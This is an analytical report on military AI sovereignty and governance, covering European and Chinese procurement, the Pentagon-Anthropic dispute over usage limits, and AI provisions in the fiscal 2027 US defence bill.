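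France has gone furthest in keeping the AI model itself domestic. It created a defence AI agency, AMIAD, in May 2024 to build some systems and manage the purchase of others. In December 2025 the defence ministry signed a framework agreement that gives all the armed forces access to models and services from Mistral, a Paris company. The ministry runs the models on French infrastructure, so neither Mistral nor a foreign government can easily switch them off. France gives up some capability with this choice, because Mistral's models are weaker than the best American ones.

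France's AI still depends on foreign companies in several other ways. The American firm Hewlett Packard Enterprise, working with the French telecoms company Orange, supplied AMIAD's classified supercomputer, which uses Nvidia chips. Mistral's largest outside investor is the Dutch company ASML, and Mistral also has American investors. Outside the defence ministry, France's domestic intelligence service has used Palantir's software since 2016. French officials have wanted a domestic replacement for most of that time, but the service renewed its contract for three more years in December 2025.

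Germany has turned to Google for cloud computing and to European start-ups for weapons. BWI, the state-owned company that runs the armed forces' computers, agreed in May 2025 to install Google's isolated cloud in its own data centres, and plans to have two physically separate copies by the end of 2027. In February 2026 parliament's budget committee approved the first orders for attack drones from Stark, based in Berlin, and Helsing, a Munich company that also develops AI for the Eurofighter jet.

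Those weapons give Germany more control over the software that finds a target, though ownership is still international. Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded Palantir, has a stake in Stark, and his involvement worried some members of parliament. German officers at NATO's headquarters also use Maven, regardless of what their own ministry buys.

How quickly a cut-off would hurt depends on the layer of technology. Users of an online model would notice within minutes. An isolated Google cloud needs no connection to Google, so the British or German armed forces could probably run one for months before a lack of security updates and spare parts became a serious problem. Chips would keep working for years after an export ban, which would mainly stop a country from adding computing capacity. Britain and Germany have therefore protected themselves fairly well against the most sudden kind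 of cut-off, even though they still buy most of the technology from the United States.

Isolation also makes it harder for American authorities to obtain data, because Google cannot hand over data it cannot access. Software that American staff help to maintain offers less assurance. According to the Swiss magazine Republik, the Swiss army concluded in an internal assessment that it could not rule out American access to data held in Palantir's products. Palantir disputes this and says that customers control their own data. A ministry could settle much of the disagreement by testing the software on an isolated network with nobody from the company present.

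### What China asks of its companies

China's armed forces can get their models from Chinese companies, over which the government has great power. In 2015 President Xi Jinping made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy, and since 2017 he has chaired a commission to carry it out. The policy is meant to move technology, people and money in both directions between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Officials have used the phrase less in public since it began to attract American sanctions, but the policy has continued.

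Military-civil fusion relies largely on subsidies, investment funds, shared laboratories and easier entry to military contracts, and does not oblige every AI company to work for the People's Liberation Army (PLA). But the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property and services in an emergency. A Chinese company that published a list of forbidden military uses, as Anthropic did, could not expect a court to protect it.

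The state also influences companies in less formal ways. Companies of any size usually have a Communist Party committee, and in 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake and a board seat in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, mostly to control what ByteDance's apps show. Executives also remember November 2020, when regulators stopped the financial company Ant from selling shares days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them.

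Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai warned in a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security that Americans often mistake the strategy's aims for its results. Procurement records are a better guide to those results. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University examined 343 of the PLA's AI contracts from 2020. They found that most suppliers were private technology companies founded since 2010, and that few of the companies were under American sanctions.

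Three other Georgetown researchers, Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, later examined 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms groups and research institutes with long military ties were still the leading winners. But 1,560 organisations won at least one contract, and nearly three-quarters of the 338 that won two or more were companies from outside the traditional defence industry. One of the most successful was iFlytek Digital, an offshoot of the speech-recognition company iFlytek.

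These studies suggest that the PLA has opened its market to newcomers more than its critics assume. They do not show that newcomers do the most important work, because the notices leave out secret contracts and a small data-labelling job counts as much as a command system. They also do not show coercion, since a young company may bid because it wants the money, as many American ones do.

### The PLA and DeepSeek

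The best-known case of possible military use involves DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose cheap and capable models startled American investors in January 2025. In June 2025, an American official told Reuters that the company was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, and that it appeared more than 150 times in PLA procurement records. The official spoke anonymously and did not publish the records.

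Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek and can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour on support missions. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters also found a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's competing model, Qwen.

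This evidence shows strong interest, but a tender describes only what a unit wants to buy, and a research demonstration is not a system in service. It is also little evidence of DeepSeek's own involvement, because the company publishes its models' weights and Norinco or a university could have used them without asking. PLA researchers had earlier done the same with the American company Meta's Llama model, although its licence forbade military use.

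The PLA may therefore need less from DeepSeek than the Pentagon needs from OpenAI, unless DeepSeek stops publishing its weights or the PLA wants the company to train a version on secret data.

### Where the friction goes

The Chinese government can prevent a public refusal like Anthropic's, but this does not make its armed forces good at using AI. Bresnick reviewed 64 articles that Chinese defence specialists published between 2016 and 2022 and found many concerns about military data, communications networks, and testing. Several writers doubted that AI systems would be reliable enough in war. Amodei made the same objection about Claude, but a Chinese engineer who shares it has to raise it internally, where officers under pressure to show progress may ignore it.

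Small companies still find it difficult to enter the market. Suppliers of secret work need official approval of their security arrangements, much as American companies need accreditation, and established state firms have better connections. Corruption has made entry harder. In July 2023 the PLA's equipment department asked the public for evidence of wrongdoing in purchases going back to 2017. Li Shangfu, who ran the department for most of that period and then became defence minister, lost his post that October. The Communist Party later expelled him for taking bribes.

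Chinese companies also have foreign customers, investors and suppliers to lose. The United States put iFlytek and the image-recognition company SenseTime on a trade blacklist in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, and SenseTime had to postpone its share sale in 2021 after further American restrictions. A company that expects military work to lead to similar restrictions has good reason to hide that work or leave it to a subsidiary. It could also do as little of the work as possible, which is harder for the Chinese government to detect than a refusal.

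China most resembles the European countries in its dependence on foreign chips, because its companies have relied heavily on Nvidia. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The training kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the finished model, and the release was delayed by months.

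## Who should set the limits on military AI

Chinese developers can object to military uses of their models only in private, but Anthropic objected publicly, and Americans still disagree about who should have made the final decision. Pentagon officials think elected leaders and the commanders under them should decide how the military uses AI. Anthropic and its supporters think a company should be free to refuse some uses without punishment. Others want Congress to write the rules, and some critics think the armed forces should not use commercial models for intelligence or targeting at all.

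### Elected leaders and their commanders

Hegseth mainly argued that Anthropic lacked the authority to set limits, because voters can remove a president but not the company's head. This argument applies whether or not Anthropic's two limits were wise. A company that can refuse to help watch Americans can also refuse to help defend Taiwan, perhaps because it has customers in China, and nobody elected it to decide either matter. The armed forces also have their own checks, since soldiers must refuse plainly illegal orders and military lawyers advise commanders on targets.

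The argument is weaker where Congress has passed no law. "Any lawful use" includes everything that Congress has not yet forbidden, and voters cannot punish officials for programmes kept secret from them.

AI developers that accept an "any lawful use" clause take the government's word about what the law allows, as large phone companies did after the attacks of September 2001. President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk without a court order, and the companies handed them over. Qwest, which served mainly western states, refused because its lawyers doubted that the request was legal, USA Today reported in 2006. The government later obtained secret court orders under the Patriot Act, but in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the act did not authorise the programme.

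AI also weakens one of the government's internal checks, which is that employees might object or talk to a reporter. An agency that wants to track protesters needs far fewer analysts if it has a model that accepts every request.

People can agree with Hegseth that a company should not supervise military operations without accepting his decision to exclude Anthropic as a security risk instead of letting it decline the business. Two federal courts have disagreed with each other about that exclusion.

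### The aircraft-maker comparison

Defenders of the Pentagon often compare AI developers with aircraft makers, which do not tell the air force where to fly. The comparison works well for individual operations, since few people would want Boeing's executives to approve each bombing raid, and Anthropic says it never sought that role. It also suits a model on a classified network better than it first appears, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version and the supplier cannot switch off the old one.

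Aircraft makers set limits on how their aircraft are flown. A flight manual gives the highest safe speed and the heaviest safe load, because the maker knows how far its tests went. The air force can let a pilot exceed those limits in an emergency, but it takes responsibility if the wing breaks. Similarly, Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for them. If the comparison holds, Anthropic should have to give the Pentagon its test results and a clear warning, but the Pentagon should make the final decision.

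That reasoning does not help Anthropic defend its limit on surveillance, because Amodei's main worry was that Claude would be too good at surveillance. The limit was a moral and political choice, and Anthropic has to defend it as one.

The comparison with aircraft is least useful when a model makes mistakes. Engineers can bend a wing until it snaps, and they understand fairly well why it does. No comparable test exists for a language model, which may answer a question correctly and then get a reworded version wrong. The Pentagon therefore cannot rely on its own testing as much as it can with an aircraft, and it needs the developer's experience more.

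Manufacturers do not always share what they know about their products. Boeing's manuals for 737 MAX pilots left out a software feature that could push the aircraft's nose down, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. An AI developer could be just as secretive, or it might not know about a fault in its own system.

Aircraft can also overrule their users. The F-16 has software that takes control and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, which has saved pilots who had lost consciousness. The US Air Force helped develop the software, tested it and lets pilots override it. Anthropic, by contrast, chose most of Claude's refusals itself, and an analyst cannot override them. The Pentagon's complaint about this is fair, but it could deal with much of the problem by requiring suppliers to list the kinds of request their models refuse and to provide an override for authorised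 staff.

Aircraft makers also have more power than the comparison implies. An air force that owns a fighter may still need the maker's technical data to repair it. Government auditors had raised this problem with the F-35, and the U.S. House of Representatives' latest defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on the data needed to maintain the aircraft.

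Lawmakers are trying to reduce this dependence more generally. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that both chambers' summer versions of the bill made "government purpose rights" the default. These rights normally let the government use technical data for its own purposes and share it with another contractor. The Senate Armed Services Committee also wanted contractors to justify any restrictions on technical data, and troops to be able to repair their own equipment in urgent conditions. But frontier models often reach the Pentagon through commercial suppliers and subcontractors, and Field reports that the Senate version did not settle how the new rights would apply to those firms.

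### A company's right to refuse

Anthropic's supporters in court included a technology trade association, employees of rival developers, and former officers and officials. Under the most modest version of their position, a company could refuse certain uses before signing a contract but would have no power over soldiers in the field. If it refused, the government could buy elsewhere but not retaliate.

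A refusal can do some good even if another supplier takes the contract. By refusing, Qwest protected its own customers' phone records, though not those of other companies' customers. Anthropic prevented very little directly, because the Pentagon soon had models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, but its refusal made the public aware of a gap in the law. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) linked the company's concerns to limits that senators proposed in June.

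Companies can abuse a right to refuse, and the reported Starlink shutdown in Ukraine shows the danger of an executive imposing a new limit during a battle. The right to refuse should therefore largely end once the company signs a contract. If the customer later breaks the terms, the company should be able to end the contract, but only after giving the customer enough notice to replace its product.

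Companies may also choose limits that leave some people unprotected. Rosen, who runs a technology-policy programme at Oxford, points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners, an issue that has long worried America's allies. Both companies promised more protection to Americans, who make up much of their staff and can vote for the politicians who regulate them.

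The legitimacy of a refusal also depends on how many companies join it. If all the leading developers refuse the same use, which Google and OpenAI employees came close to asking for, they in effect make a rule for the whole country.

Antitrust law already discourages AI developers from jointly refusing military work. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that lawyers in Washington, D.C., broke the law when they jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. A boycott over surveillance differs from one over pay, but a cautious company lawyer would still advise against it. Senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to this year's defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). An exemption for sharing safety research would be useful, but one that let developers agree on which military customers or uses to refuse would give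 a handful of executives far more power than Anthropic ever had.

### Keeping commercial models out

Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, who had helped to organise the 2018 staff protests at Google, made a strong case against relying on these companies in a 2024 paper, before the Anthropic dispute. They argued that commercial models are a poor basis for intelligence and targeting, regardless of who sets the rules. Developers train the models partly on ordinary people's personal data, which may then help an army, including a hostile one, to find targets. Attackers can also study or tamper with the public material used to train them. They concluded that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial models.

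Congress has accepted a related argument about missile defence. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*, the fiscal 2026 defence law makes missile defence an "inherently governmental function", which only federal employees or the armed forces may perform. SpaceX and other companies had hoped to own a missile-defence system and charge the Pentagon a subscription for it. Critics feared that a contractor could shut the system off. But Congress did nothing about subscriptions for surveillance and targeting software, such as the Maven Smart System, as Tech Policy Press complains.

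The distinction is hard to defend on principle, because a company that withdrew Maven during a war could also do great harm, even if it could not let a missile through. The practical difference is that the Pentagon already depends on Maven, whereas nobody had yet built the new missile-defence system.

Government ownership gives the best protection against misconduct by a company, but it removes a safeguard against misconduct by the government. Qwest could refuse the National Security Agency's request for customers' call records because it was a separate company with its own lawyers. A government laboratory could train a model to never refuse an instruction, and its staff would be public employees bound by secrecy rules. The case for public ownership is therefore much stronger if Congress also limits what officials may do with the model.

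### Rules made by Congress

In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called for limits in the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The centre is a left-leaning think tank, but the case for legislation does not depend on its politics. A law applies whichever company supplies the model, and a new defence secretary cannot repeal it. It also keeps a scrupulous company from losing business to a less scrupulous one. Because voters elect Congress, legislation also answers Hegseth's objection to company executives writing the rules.

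Private contracts have none of these advantages. Rosen says they are no substitute for public rules, and notes that OpenAI negotiated its safeguards quickly, behind closed doors and without congressional oversight.

Congress is slow, however. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reviews the AI provisions of the fiscal 2026 law, which gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Developers will release several generations of models in that time. The law also defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, which could exclude a powerful model that only a small targeting or intelligence team uses.

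Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could let detailed rules on autonomous weapons expire after a year or two, so that lawmakers have to revise them. This would keep the rules current, but they would lapse if Congress were deadlocked. It would be safer to let the technical standards expire and make the basic prohibitions permanent.

A president may also ignore a law or interpret it loosely. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, won a provision on human responsibility for the use of force and then voted against the Senate committee's bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Kelly objected to the cost and to a lack of transparency, citing President Trump's defiance of Congress in going to war with Iran. If the executive will not follow Congress on war, a rule about software offers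 little protection by itself. Someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general whom the president cannot easily dismiss, has to be able to see the secret records and report a breach.

Opinion polls give Congress only rough guidance. In a 28-country Ipsos survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots around the end of 2020, 61% of respondents opposed using lethal autonomous weapons. The campaign was seeking a ban, and respondents did not have to weigh the weapons' military value. Michael Horowitz, who later worked on the Pentagon's directive, found in experiments published in 2016 that Americans became more supportive when the weapons would protect US troops or when other countries were developing them. Neither Ipsos nor Horowitz asked these respondents whether a company, a general or Congress should set the limits.

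### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) almost every year to set defence policy. Because lawmakers treat it as essential, they attach many other measures to it. The main AI proposals changed as the bill for fiscal 2027 moved through Congress.

| Version | Date | Main provisions on military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 law, for comparison | December 2025 | The Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days if it waives its rules on autonomous weapons |
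| House subcommittee text for 2027 | May 2026 | The Pentagon must update its own rules within a year, and should aim to deploy new models within 30 days of public release |
| Senate committee bill for 2027 | June 2026 | Legal standards for autonomous weapons, limits on surveillance, and a ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons |
| New texts from both chambers | 8 December 2026 | Differences between the chambers remain |

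The Senate committee went furthest, with a bill that required "appropriate levels of human judgment" and said that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. According to Arms Control Today, people would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also log failures and near misses in a central repository. The Republican majority accepted the text, most of which came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with substantial parts from one by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

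The standard in these limits, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is the one the Pentagon already uses, and it permits fully autonomous weapons. Some press coverage made the limits sound stricter. Bloomberg Tax called them a ban on "killer robots" in a headline, and O'Shaughnessy and Oyer wrote that Kelly's amendment would stop the Pentagon from removing people from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

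The Senate bill would still make a difference, because the Pentagon could not rewrite a law as it can its own directive. But Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text did not directly address the existing procedure for waiving weapons reviews, so it was unclear whether officials could still use it. If they could, much of the bill's benefit might be lost.

The bill also relied on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, but the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. Without enough testers, the office would have to approve weapons after superficial checks or delay them for months, and commanders in a hurry would press for approval.

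The House subcommittee left more for the Pentagon to decide. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* listed subjects the department's new rules must cover, such as testing, human intervention and accountability, but did not set the standard to meet. It also adopted Hegseth's target of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. By July, according to Basumallik and colleagues, the House version also required procedures to identify the commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force.

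The House text was in one respect more useful than a rule about autonomous weapons, because it expressly covered AI that recommends targets or materially influences a decision to use force, even if a person makes the final choice. Rosen argues that neither law nor policy has properly dealt with such software, although armed forces have used it in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran.

After the strike on a school in Minab early in the Iran war, the technology scholar Kevin Baker argued in The Guardian that Maven and the officials behind it were mainly to blame, not Claude. The system relied on information from 2016 or earlier, when the building was part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. "People failed to update a database," Baker wrote. If Baker is right, requiring a commander to approve the attack would not have saved anyone, but requiring the software to show the age of its information might have. *Civilian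 Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) also warned that important gaps remained in the protection of civilians, despite the Senate's efforts.

On surveillance, the Senate bill would ban the use of AI to "monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the US", according to Bloomberg Tax's summary. Read literally, this would stop a Pentagon office from using AI to follow phones across an American city, even if it had bought the data legally. Unlike OpenAI's contract, the ban would protect foreign students and tourists as well as citizens. But it would also stop a naval base from using AI to track an intruder. Officials would therefore probably demand exceptions, and the ban's value would depend on how narrow they were. Arms Control Today found the bill's protections less specific than those in other Democratic bills.

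The nuclear provision was easier to agree on. It would ban using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Democratic and Republican lawmakers had proposed such a ban in 2023, and in November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal of 2 June to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. A president could therefore make the final decision but have only minutes to question a list of targets that AI had drawn up.

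The Senate committee supported military AI and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) adds that the bill directed the department to prepare for AI agents "at scale and speed". The senators wanted more AI and more supervision, and their plans would have made the Pentagon even more dependent on its AI suppliers.

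For those suppliers, the bills dealt mainly with competition and technical data. Greater rights to technical data would not necessarily give the Pentagon a model's weights, and would not determine whether officials may punish a company for refusing a contract term. In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed a separate bill that would have the defence secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Reports would help officials learn about a model's faults, the area where the comparison with aircraft makers is weakest. Voluntary guidance would probably have little effect on a company determined to keep those faults secret.

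On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated language, which drew on its June bill and the version the House passed on 22 July. The House published a text the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the chambers still disagreed on some points. The June bill's limits on weapons and surveillance will have legal force only if they are in the text that both chambers pass and the president signs.

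Older laws require the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons, and to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. According to Lawfare, a website on national-security law, the fiscal 2026 law also lets Congress see more of the department's legal analysis. Lawmakers can therefore find out how the Pentagon interprets "lawful", but if they disagree, they have to pass another law or withhold money.
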